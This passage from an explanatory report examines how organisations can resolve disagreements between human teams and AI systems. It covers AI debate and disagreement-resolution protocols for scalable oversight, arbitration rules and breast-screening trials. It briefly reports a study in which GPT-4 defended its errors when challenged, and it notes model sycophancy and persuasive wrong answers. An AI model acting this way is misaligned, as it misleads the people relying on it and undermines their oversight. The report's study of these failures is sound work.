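Defenders of these techniques read the evidence more favourably. In a 2017 review, Stephen Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and "had a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues disagree because the studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and seldom measured accuracy. RAND, an American research organisation, reported in 2016 that intelligence papers written with structured techniques tended to consider a broader range of outcomes and implications. That helps readers, but it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were more often right.

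Heuer also argued that ACH helps colleagues understand their differences and discuss them less personally. This use matters most for comparing a team with an AI system, but it is largely untested. In the one group study that Dhami and colleagues discuss, every group used a shared version of ACH, so there was no comparison group without it. Bias persisted in every group and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. On this evidence, an investigator has good reason to use the matrix to find the row on which the two sides disagree, but little reason to use its totals to decide who is right.

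### Letting the two sides talk

After finding the point in dispute, an organisation could ask the two sides to discuss it. Researchers have mostly studied such exchanges between AI systems. In a method called debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, but a persuasive system may win with a wrong answer.

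Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested an alternative. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, asks the two systems to find the truth together:

1. Two AI "consultants" answer a question independently. The protocol starts if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, step or smaller question that explains the difference.
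3. Each reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker AI judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was right at the start. They tested two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two small models as judges. These were the average results:

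| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both consultants, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judge. But accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would have worked slightly better on average, provided the organisation knew which one was stronger. The results varied a lot between pairs of consultants. With GLM and Kimi, the protocol reached 67.6%, better than either model alone. With GPT-4o and Claude, it reached 56.5%, worse than showing the judge their separate advice (59.3%).

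A short formula explains both the advantage over debate and its limits. If *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the consultants still disagree, then:

accuracy ≈ share of cases where both end up right + *q* × share where they still disagree

In debate, the consultants never change their answers, so accuracy is *q*. A judge who can't follow the arguments has to guess between two answers and will be right about half the time, which is close to the observed accuracy. In Disagreement Resolution, the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. The result depended almost entirely on whether the consultant who was right persuaded the one who was wrong, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on the wrong answer an "agreement trap", and these traps account for nearly all of the protocol's errors.

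More capable judges needed Disagreement Resolution less. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with it than with debate, while stronger judges did about three points worse. The stronger judges could apparently learn something from the arguments of two systems that did not concede.

No people took part as consultants or judges, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a human team had to resolve a dispute with an AI system. People might give in to an AI that writes faster and more fluently than they do, or the AI might give in because, like many models, it tends to agree with users. The researchers also assumed that the consultants were honest, and chose only questions with one right answer, so they didn't test disputes about values or the meaning of a question.

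Some evidence suggests that an AI system can be too stubborn with people as well as too agreeable. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a 2025 working paper, Randazzo and colleagues studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to check its answers. When the consultants questioned its conclusions or pointed out mistakes, the model often produced more arguments for its original position. Asking it to justify an error could therefore produce a longer and more convincing case for that error.

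If one side gives in, an investigator therefore shouldn't treat that as proof that the other was right. If the human team and the AI system exchange arguments, the organisation should still keep their first answers, in case the two sides fall into an agreement trap. The exchange is most useful for finding the crux, as long as someone can check it against evidence that neither side controls. In the border case, that means ordering the sharper image of the tents before asking the AI system to defend its view of them.

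## Rules for deciding disputed cases

An organisation may have to act before it knows why its human team and its AI system disagree. It therefore needs a rule for disputed cases, and it should choose the rule before it sees the answers. Otherwise a manager can pick whichever rule gives the result they want.

In the border example, the AI system put the chance of an attack at 20% and the team put it at 65%. Six rules are available:

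| Rule | Result in the border example |
|---|---|
| Act if either side raises an alarm | The government issues a warning |
| Act only if both sides do | No warning |
| Let one side prevail | A warning if the team prevails, none if the AI does |
| Send the case to an arbiter | The arbiter orders a sharper image and then decides |
| Average the probabilities | A 42.5% chance of attack, which may or may not justify a warning |
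| Pass both views to the decision maker | A minister reads both and chooses |

### One alarm or two

The first two rules trade missed threats against false alarms. Suppose the 97% accurate AI system and the 85% accurate team from the earlier examples answer 10,000 questions, 2,000 of which involve a real threat, and each is as accurate on real threats as on harmless cases.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Team shares every AI error |
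|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 missed, 240 false alarms | 60 missed, 240 false alarms | 60 missed, 240 false alarms |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 9 missed, 1,404 false alarms | 33 missed, 1,307 false alarms | 60 missed, 1,200 false alarms |
| Act only if both do | 351 missed, 36 false alarms | 327 missed, 133 false alarms | 300 missed, 240 false alarms |

If the team's errors are independent of the AI's, acting on either alarm catches 51 threats that the AI alone would miss, with about 23 extra false alarms for each. At a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about 40 extra false alarms for each additional threat caught. If the team shares every AI error (a correlation of about 0.42 here), acting on either alarm misses as many threats as the AI alone and raises five times as many false alarms. Requiring both alarms then prevents none of the AI's false alarms and misses five times as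 many threats as the AI alone.

An organisation should measure how much the team's and the AI's missed threats overlap separately from how much their false alarms overlap, because the two can differ. A team may miss the same threats as the AI but raise quite different false alarms. The "both" rule would then be useful because it would remove many false alarms, but the "either" rule would add false alarms without catching more threats.

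The hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person breaks ties, allows compromises between the two rules. Berger and colleagues show that the AI's alarm threshold controls the balance. If the AI flags every case, an alarm from either person is enough, and if it flags none, both people have to raise one. Thresholds in between give intermediate results.

### Averaging, or passing both views on

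Averaging the human and AI judgements requires no arbiter and can work well. Lehner and Yeo cite three studies in which a formula that combined the two was more accurate than either alone. But a simple average gives both sides equal weight, and choosing better weights requires a record of past performance.

An average is also too cautious when the two sides have different evidence. Suppose an attack and an exercise start out equally likely, and each side has separate evidence that raises the chance of an attack to 70%. The average is still 70%, but the combined evidence justifies about 84%. In the border example, a government that only used the average would never look at the tents, but it can use the average to decide what to do tonight and still order the image.

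Passing both views on to the decision maker is best for disputes about values. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes between two questions about AI-written medical notes. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a factual question, so someone should settle it. But clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and their disagreement is worth keeping. Passing on both views of a factual question leaves the decision maker to settle it, usually with very little time.

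### How accurate an arbiter has to be

Let *p* be the yield, the share of disputes in which the AI is wrong. Let *s* be the share of disputes the arbiter decides correctly, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *c* the cost of adjudicating one dispute. For each dispute, the expected losses are:

- keeping the AI's answer: *pL*
- using the arbiter: (1 − *s*)*L* + *c*

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

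net gain = *L*(*p* + *s* − 1) − *c*

This assumes that all wrong answers are equally costly and that the arbiter is equally accurate whichever side is right.

If the AI system and team in the example make independent errors, *p* is 0.149, so the AI is wrong in about 15 of every 100 disputes. Suppose a wrong answer costs $5,000 and adjudication costs $200. An arbiter who is right 95% of the time saves about $295 per dispute compared with accepting the AI's answer. An arbiter who is right 80% of the time is wrong in 20 of every 100 disputes, which is worse than accepting the AI's answer even if adjudication is free. An arbiter has to be right more than 89% of the time to be worth the $200.

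That is a demanding standard for someone who simply answers the question again. A second person who is also right 85% of the time, independently of everyone else, would leave overall accuracy almost exactly where it was. In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is each person's, such a tie-breaker improves on the AI only when:

*a* ÷ (1 − *a*) < [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)]²

People who are right 85% of the time have odds of about 5.7 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds gives 32 to 1, which corresponds to an AI accuracy of just under 97%. Shared errors make the tie-breaker even less useful. Berger and colleagues compared the hybrid confirmation tree with the AI alone on six datasets. The AI alone was more accurate on all six, even where it was only slightly better than a single person.

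The required standard rises as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Yield | Arbiter accuracy needed if free | Needed at $200 per dispute | Net gain from a 95% accurate arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 61% | 65% | about $1,480 |
| 97% | 15% | 85% | 89% | about $295 |
| 99.5% | 3% | 97% | over 100% | about −$310 |

(If the AI is less accurate than the team, the yield is above 50% and the sensible comparison is with keeping the team's answer. The net gain is then *L*(*s* − *p*) − *c*.)

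In the last row, even a perfect arbiter would save only about $138 per dispute and would cost $200. The organisation could reserve arbitration for questions where a mistake costs more than about $7,200. It might also pay for arbitration to learn about the AI. A perfect arbiter would find one AI error in every 36 disputes, so arbitration would pay for itself if each error found was worth more than about $2,200 to the developers.

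The direction of a dispute matters too. With independent errors, the example produces 1,215 disputes in which only the team raises an alarm, and the AI is wrong in 4% of them. In the 495 disputes where only the AI raises an alarm, it is wrong in 41%. An organisation that cared equally about all errors would therefore send the arbiter the AI's lone alarms. But missed threats are often far more costly. When only the team raises an alarm:

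net gain = *ps* × loss from a missed threat − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) × loss from a false alarm − *c*

If a missed threat costs $100,000 and a false alarm costs $5,000, an arbiter who is right only 80% of the time gains about $2,200 per dispute in which only the team raised an alarm.

### Should the arbiter know which answer came from the AI?

People judge the same work differently depending on who they think produced it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), evaluators of literary style chose the AI-written text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them. AI evaluators showed a similar bias, so using an AI as the arbiter doesn't remove it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source labels also biased people's judgements of arguments, and that frequent use of AI did not seem to protect them.

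Hiding the source of an answer is quite practical when the answers are short. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, had senior radiologists check readings of newborns' brain scans without knowing whether they came from an AI or a junior radiologist. The senior radiologists guessed the source correctly 26.8% of the time and incorrectly 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time. He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, ran a similar test with heart scans. According to *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, the cardiologists could not tell the sources apart, and substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. Long reports are harder to disguise because their style may reveal the source,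 but a neutral editor could reduce both the human and AI reports to lists of claims.

The best evidence against hiding the source is a randomised test in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026). Four radiologists checked mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. When they knew the source, they corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors, compared with 13.6% when they did not. Their final decisions were also more accurate when they knew. They had read a summary of the AI's common mistakes, so knowing the source may have helped them know what to look for. They were also reviewing one set of marks, whereas an arbiter compares two answers.

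Knowing which answer came from the AI can also help an arbiter decide how much to trust their own reading of the evidence. If the AI is right in 85% of disputes, the odds are about 5.7 to 1 in its favour before the arbiter looks at anything. If the arbiter's own reading is right 80% of the time, it carries odds of only 4 to 1. An arbiter who knows the source and reasons correctly will then always side with the AI and catch none of its errors. One who doesn't know the source will follow their own reading and be right in 80% of disputes instead of 85%. A reading that is right 95% of the time carries odds of 19 to 1, which is enough to overrule the AI.

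The arbiter can record two verdicts on each disputed case, the first without knowing which answer came from the AI, and the second after learning this and seeing how each side has done on similar questions. The organisation acts on the second verdict and uses the first to study the AI's errors.

### What the arbiter sees and records

Giving an arbiter new evidence is the most promising way to make them more accurate than the two sides, because an arbiter with only the original file will find the same questions hard. But new evidence can also mislead. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), arbiters said that earlier mammograms had changed their decision in 60% of the cases that had them. The figure was 66% among the cancers for which they had wrongly overruled the AI. Seeking evidence on the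 exact point in dispute, such as a sharper image of the tents, is safer than giving the arbiter more material in general.

The arbiter should also be free to reject both answers. In *Peerify* (2026), two AI models labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person settled their disagreements with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled. The person chose one model's label about 49% of the time and the other's about 41%. In the remaining 10% or so, the person judged both labels wrong.

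The arbiter should give a full answer rather than only name the side that is right, because it can agree with a side's verdict but not with the rest of its answer. In the proof-grading study described earlier, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, the AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 marks. Of the 45 proofs that they passed and the human grader failed, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. When the AI arbiter agreed with the human that such a proof should fail, it gave 0 or 1, which differed from the human's mark by an average of 2.9 points.

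Arbiters also disagree with each other. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines to decide which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers asked. An organisation can have two arbiters judge some disputes separately to find out how much its results depend on the choice of arbiter.

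### Keeping score

When outcomes become known, the organisation can score both sides and the arbiter. A common score for a probability is its squared distance from the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, so lower scores are better. If the attack comes, the AI's 20% scores 0.64 and the team's 65% scores 0.12. A few hundred cases would show which side to trust on which questions, though a single case proves little.

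The arbiter needs two scores, one for disputes the AI got right and one for disputes it got wrong. In the example, an arbiter who always sided with the AI would be right 85% of the time but never catch an AI error.

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. If a parole board keeps someone in prison, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another crime. Lehner and Yeo consider replacing an old parole algorithm with a new one. Reporters can find crimes by people whom only the new algorithm would have released, but not the crimes it prevented, so it may look worse than the old one even if it is more accurate. If the board gets advice from both, a review of a crime can expose either algorithm's mistake. For the same reason, an organisation should keep a record of the rejected answer in every dispute. Where mistakes do little harm, it could also follow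 each side in a random half of disputes to see outcomes it would otherwise miss.

### Checking cases that nobody disputed

Scores on disputed cases leave out the errors that both sides made. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person checked the items where either of two AI judges disagreed with the official label. The paper presents the corrected results only as a sensitivity analysis, because labels that neither judge disputed could also be wrong.

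To find shared errors, the organisation has to check a large random sample of agreements. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second check of 40 decisions found no disagreements, but the true disagreement rate could still have been as high as about 7%. An auditor needs about 150 checks without an error to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of agreed answers are wrong, and about 600 to show that fewer than 0.5% are. The second checker in that study was another AI model, which might have shared the first one's mistakes, so an auditor should check answers against outcomes or new evidence where possible.

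An audit also gives an estimate of the detection rate. With a correlation of 0.2, the example produced 8,534 agreements, and the disputes revealed 133 AI errors. If an auditor checks 150 agreements and finds three wrong, that suggests about 170 hidden errors and a detection rate of 44%. But three errors in 150 are compatible with anything from about 35 to 490 hidden errors, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

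The sample should include both agreements that there is a threat and agreements that there is none. One of the two screening centres that Warren and colleagues studied already sends women to arbitration when both readers want to recall them for more tests. This can catch shared false alarms, but not cancers that both readers missed.

The auditor should also take extra cases from the most dangerous categories, because a high overall agreement rate can hide errors in them. In an example from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, an AI judge agrees with clinicians 90% of the time but misses five unsafe medical notes. The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if they are common, but none if those five are the only ones.

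The arbiter can check some of the cases on which both sides agreed without knowing which ones they are. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), people judged 27 disputes between two automated graders, along with matched cases on which the graders agreed. If an organisation mixes such cases in with the disputes, the arbiter can't assume that one side must be wrong.

### A standing human veto

Some organisations may prefer a simpler rule in which the human team's answer always prevails. This rule is easiest to justify when the AI's record is a poor guide, as in a new kind of crisis or after someone has tampered with its data. The rule also makes clear who is responsible.

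A veto can also protect the organisation from blame. Lehner and Yeo describe a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a self-driving Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. A report published about a week earlier had found that Cruise's taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable human drivers. California still withdrew the company's licence, and its owner, General Motors, took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo attribute this response to the fact that a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian.

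Lehner and Yeo apply the same idea to an invented hospital. An AI raises the value of the hospital's diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 per patient. But people usually notice when the AI causes a doctor to miss a cancer, and seldom when it helps a doctor find one. After subtracting the harm the hospital suffers from blame, it is left with 0.15, so it does better without the AI even though its patients do worse. This explains why managers might want a veto, but it does not show that a veto leads to better decisions.

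The main argument against a veto is that it loses the AI's advantage. If the team wins every disagreement, the final answers are the same as the team's answers. In the example, assuming independent errors, the veto would correct 255 AI errors but introduce 1,455 human errors.

A one-way veto is easier to defend. If the team can stop a military strike but cannot order one against the AI's advice, the organisation is using the "both" rule, which suits actions that are hard to undo. If the team can issue a warning but cannot cancel the AI's, it is using the "either" rule. In both cases, the organisation can make the veto hold only until an arbiter has reviewed the dispute.

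### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act gives people the power to override high-risk AI systems, but does not generally require human judgement to prevail in a dispute. It goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in CCTV footage to a database without the person's involvement. Under the current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two suitably qualified and authorised people have separately checked and confirmed it. With two reviewers, either can therefore block action by refusing to confirm. According to the Commission's examples, remote biometric identification does not include systems that only verify a claimed identity, or a stadium entrance where people step in front of the camera.

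The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date for this category at 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

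The two people may see the AI's match before they decide, so they are reviewing its answer rather than judging separately. The wording also allows them to share their conclusions with each other. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, they can belong to the same organisation, one of them can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks could be enough. If each independently rejects 80% of false matches, 4% will get past both, but 20% will if the second person simply follows the first. In the Mayfield case, three examiners agreed on a false match.

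## Human and AI readers in breast screening

Most of the evidence on how arbiters handle disputes between people and AI systems comes from breast screening. In double reading, two trained readers each examine a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes this as the European standard, while the United States normally uses a single reader.

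Second readers find cancers that first readers miss. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82 by recalling 612 more women.

Researchers can replace one reader with an AI system and leave the rest of the process unchanged. The human and the AI then answer the same yes/no question separately, and they disagree in thousands of cases. Later diagnoses eventually give researchers a way to find out which was right. Some women who are sent home develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. Others have a cancer that the service finds at the next round of screening, which in the UK is three years later. In both cases, the readers may have been wrong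 to send the woman home.

The two human readings are often not fully independent, because many British services let the second reader see the first reader's decision. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined 1.1 million screenings in England and found that second readers were blind to that decision in only 34% of them. When the first reader had recalled a woman, blind second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who were not blind. When the first reader had not recalled her, blinding made almost no difference to how often second readers disagreed.

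The centres had not adopted blinding at random, so part of the gap may come from other differences between them. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, which blinding cannot explain. Both groups of centres found cancers at nearly the same rate (8.8 and 8.6 per 1,000 women). But Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of screening without arbitration in which blind double reading caught 83% of cancers and open double reading caught 76%.

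### ScreenTrustCAD

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, two radiologists and a commercial AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women without seeing each other's results. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall her. They could see which readers had flagged her, the AI's score, and the areas the AI had marked.

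The AI was about as good as the radiologists at finding cancer. The trial found 269 cancers, of which the AI had flagged 246 and at least one of the two radiologists had flagged 250 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*).

A later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, covers 54,991 of the women and divides the flagged cases by who had flagged them:

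| Who flagged the woman | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancer rate among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

In the discussion, radiologists recalled women flagged only by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but cancer was far more common among the recalled women whom only the AI had flagged. This does not necessarily mean that the radiologists dismissed many real cancers that the AI had found.

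The 22% cannot show that, because it covers only the 86 women recalled after discussion. The trial did no further tests on the 1,800 who were not recalled, and the rate would be 22% however many of them had cancer. If none did, the discussion caught every cancer that only the AI had flagged, but if 57 did, it caught a quarter.

The rates do not even prove that radiologists demanded stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague. They might have recalled every woman whose chance of cancer seemed to be above 2%, whoever had flagged her. The women flagged only by the AI might have included 86 with a 22% chance of cancer and 1,800 with almost none, and those flagged by only one radiologist might have included 263 with a 3.4% chance and 1,595 with almost none. The same standard would then produce the first two rows of the table. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*,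 the researchers similarly say that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case a low recall rate need not mean mistrust.

The comparison between those two rows is also uneven, because a woman flagged only by the AI had been cleared by two radiologists, while a woman flagged by only one radiologist had been cleared by the other radiologist and the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists discussing the case more likely to dismiss the AI's flag.

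The third and fourth rows are better matched because in each, two readers flagged the mammogram and one did not. After discussion, the radiologists recalled 57% of the women when the AI was the dissenter and 39% when a radiologist was. They found nine cancers in the first group and 61 in the second. The radiologists seem to have given the AI's opinion too little weight here, although nobody yet knows how many cancers they dismissed in either group. The researchers plan to count interval cancers once enough time has passed.

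The rows in which only radiologists flagged a woman matter most for finding AI errors. Radiologists flagged 2,487 women whom the AI had passed and found 18 cancers among them, or about one cancer missed by the AI for every 138 disagreements of this kind. The AI alone flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and it marked the correct location in all 19.

### Arbitration in the NHS

Warren and colleagues used old mammograms, mostly from 2016, so they did not have to wait for later diagnoses. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602, excluding the others mainly because the AI could not process their mammograms. The human arm used the decisions of each woman's two original readers. In the AI arm, Google's mammography system replaced the second reader.

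Working in pairs, 22 present-day readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases. One centre sent them only cases on which the two original readers disagreed, while the other also sent cases in which both wanted to recall the woman. The arbiters had each woman's previous mammograms, where these existed. They knew which opinion was the AI's, because its marks appeared on the images and the human readers' notes were on paper.

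Of the women screened, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table shows the share of these 723 that each arm would have recalled. "Before" means that at least one of the two readers marked the woman for recall.

| | Human arm before | Human arm after | AI arm before | AI arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
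| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the service does not recall for further tests. The 100% in the first row is automatic because that row includes only cancers that the original readers led the service to find.

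Arbitration spared healthy women unnecessary tests, as screening services intend, but it also removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in recalling women with interval cancers. Before arbitration, the AI arm would have recalled 44 of the 136 women with interval cancers, compared with 21 in the human arm. After arbitration, these numbers fell to 12 and 8. The AI arm was statistically no worse than the human arm overall, but it did not find cancers appreciably earlier.

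The arbiters overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. Of the 93 women, 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The arbiters did very well by the measure Warren and colleagues use, which compares the 93 with the 2,307 times arbiters correctly overruled the AI, out of 3,124 recalls of women without cancer.

The comparison looks worse for the cancers that the original readers had not found. The AI had recalled about 105 women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbiters overruled 80 of those recalls (76%). They also overruled 74% of its recalls of women without cancer, so they were no better than chance at telling its correct recalls of these cancers from its false alarms. They overruled the AI only about 4% of the time on cancers that the original readers had found.

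The arbiters had similar training to the original readers and much the same images, so they unsurprisingly found the same cancers hard to see. A second opinion like this is useful for confirming what people can already recognise, but it is a poor way to find out whether an AI system has noticed something that people miss.

### Right for the wrong reason

Some of the 93 overruled recalls were less impressive than they first appear. For 84 of the women, expert radiologists had marked where the cancer was or where it later appeared. Warren and colleagues compared those places with the AI's marks:

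| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other area | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, the AI gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Chance alone would produce some cases like this. The AI flagged about 7% of women without cancer. If it had flagged the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers at the same rate, regardless of what their images showed, it would have "correctly" recalled about 26 of them. An arbiter who saw nothing wrong in the marked area judged the AI's evidence correctly, even if a recall might have led someone to the real cancer.

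An organisation that scores an AI system only on its verdicts will credit it with some accidental discoveries. In screening, the marks show which discoveries were accidental. If an AI system gave only a label or a probability, nobody could separate the 36 from the 48.

The arbiters still overruled those 48 recalls in which the AI had found at least one cancer. There are several possible reasons:

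- The AI showed boxes but no confidence scores, so arbiters could not tell a strong warning from a marginal one.
- False marks may have distracted them. The 93 overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.
- Three-quarters of the 93 had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI did not use earlier images, and an arbiter who saw no change since the last visit may have taken that as reassurance.

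In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless. Most said they "somewhat trusted" it.

### Less reading, more disputes

Replacing the second reader with AI in the NHS study halved the number of ordinary readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimated the overall saving in reading time at about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but their published counts give about 34% under the same assumption. Services would still need two human readers for the 8.7% of women whose mammograms the AI could not process.

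A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used the same AI system on the mammograms of a larger group, 115,973 women from five NHS services, apparently including the same two centres. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). In a simulation, a human paired with the AI detected 231 cancers that two humans missed, and missed 40 that the two humans detected. The simulated pairing reduced reading time by 32%.

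The simulation suggested that pairing a reader with the AI would find 18% to 20% more cancers. In the other study, where real arbiters had to decide, the number of cancers found rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting the errors a second opinion could reveal is likely to overestimate its value in the same way, unless the arbiters can recognise those errors.

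The companion study also shows that disagreements can reveal a fault before anyone knows the outcomes. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 screening sites in two services in 2023, it flagged 11% of women for recall at one service and 12% at the other. The first human readers flagged 4% and 5%. The researchers had set the AI's threshold using mammograms from years earlier, and the newer ones were different enough to make it far too sensitive. They noticed after about two weeks and raised the threshold, which reduced its recall rates to 7% and 10%.

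### An extra look at the AI's lone flags

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,889 women in GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen. Two people read each woman's mammograms and others arbitrated as usual, all without access to the AI's results. Once they had finished, the researchers gave arbiters the AI's results for 1,345 women whom the AI would have recalled but the service had not.

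Arbiters recalled 55 of these women (4.1%), and 11 of those recalled had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the total by 10%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade. Arbiters had already reviewed four of the 11 women during ordinary arbitration and decided not to recall them.

The extra work was modest, since 63% of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Three of the 11 cancers were found in those quick reviews. The most common reason for dismissing a flag was that the image had not changed since the woman's last mammogram (54%), followed by benign-looking features (30%).

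The results closely resemble those for the AI's lone flags in ScreenTrustCAD, where 4.6% of the women flagged were recalled after discussion and 22% of those recalled had cancer. Here too, nobody knows how many of the dismissed flags, 1,290 in this case, were correct, because the women have not yet had three years of follow-up. Judging by the cancers known so far, an arbiter who dismissed all 1,345 flags would have been right 99% of the time but would have missed all 11 cancers.

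Arbiters may pay more attention to an AI system that raises fewer alarms. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw an alert when they had judged a mammogram normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. There were 2,233 alerts in 260,739 examinations, or fewer than one in 100. The AI in GEMINI flagged about one in eight women for the extra look. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.8% of the flags in GEMINI. Rarer alerts should also be more accurate, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the radiologists' attention.

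### When the second reader sees the first reading

The randomised test by Sossavi and colleagues in Strasbourg, described earlier, involved review instead of separate reading. It used the mammograms of 220 women, including 95 cancers, a far higher proportion than a screening service would see.

The correction rate was 13.6% when the source of the first reading was hidden and 19.1% when it was named. These appear to be percentages of all cases, including those with nothing to correct, because by the paper's count second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or about 48%. According to the abstract, the rate rose because second readers learned that the first reader was an AI. But the detailed results combine cases with AI and human first readers, so the effect for the AI alone could be larger or smaller.

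In a separate analysis, when the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those about benign masses. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not. Telling readers the source therefore seems to have led them to correct more errors without making them noticeably more likely to reject a correct mark, though 13 cases are too few to be sure.

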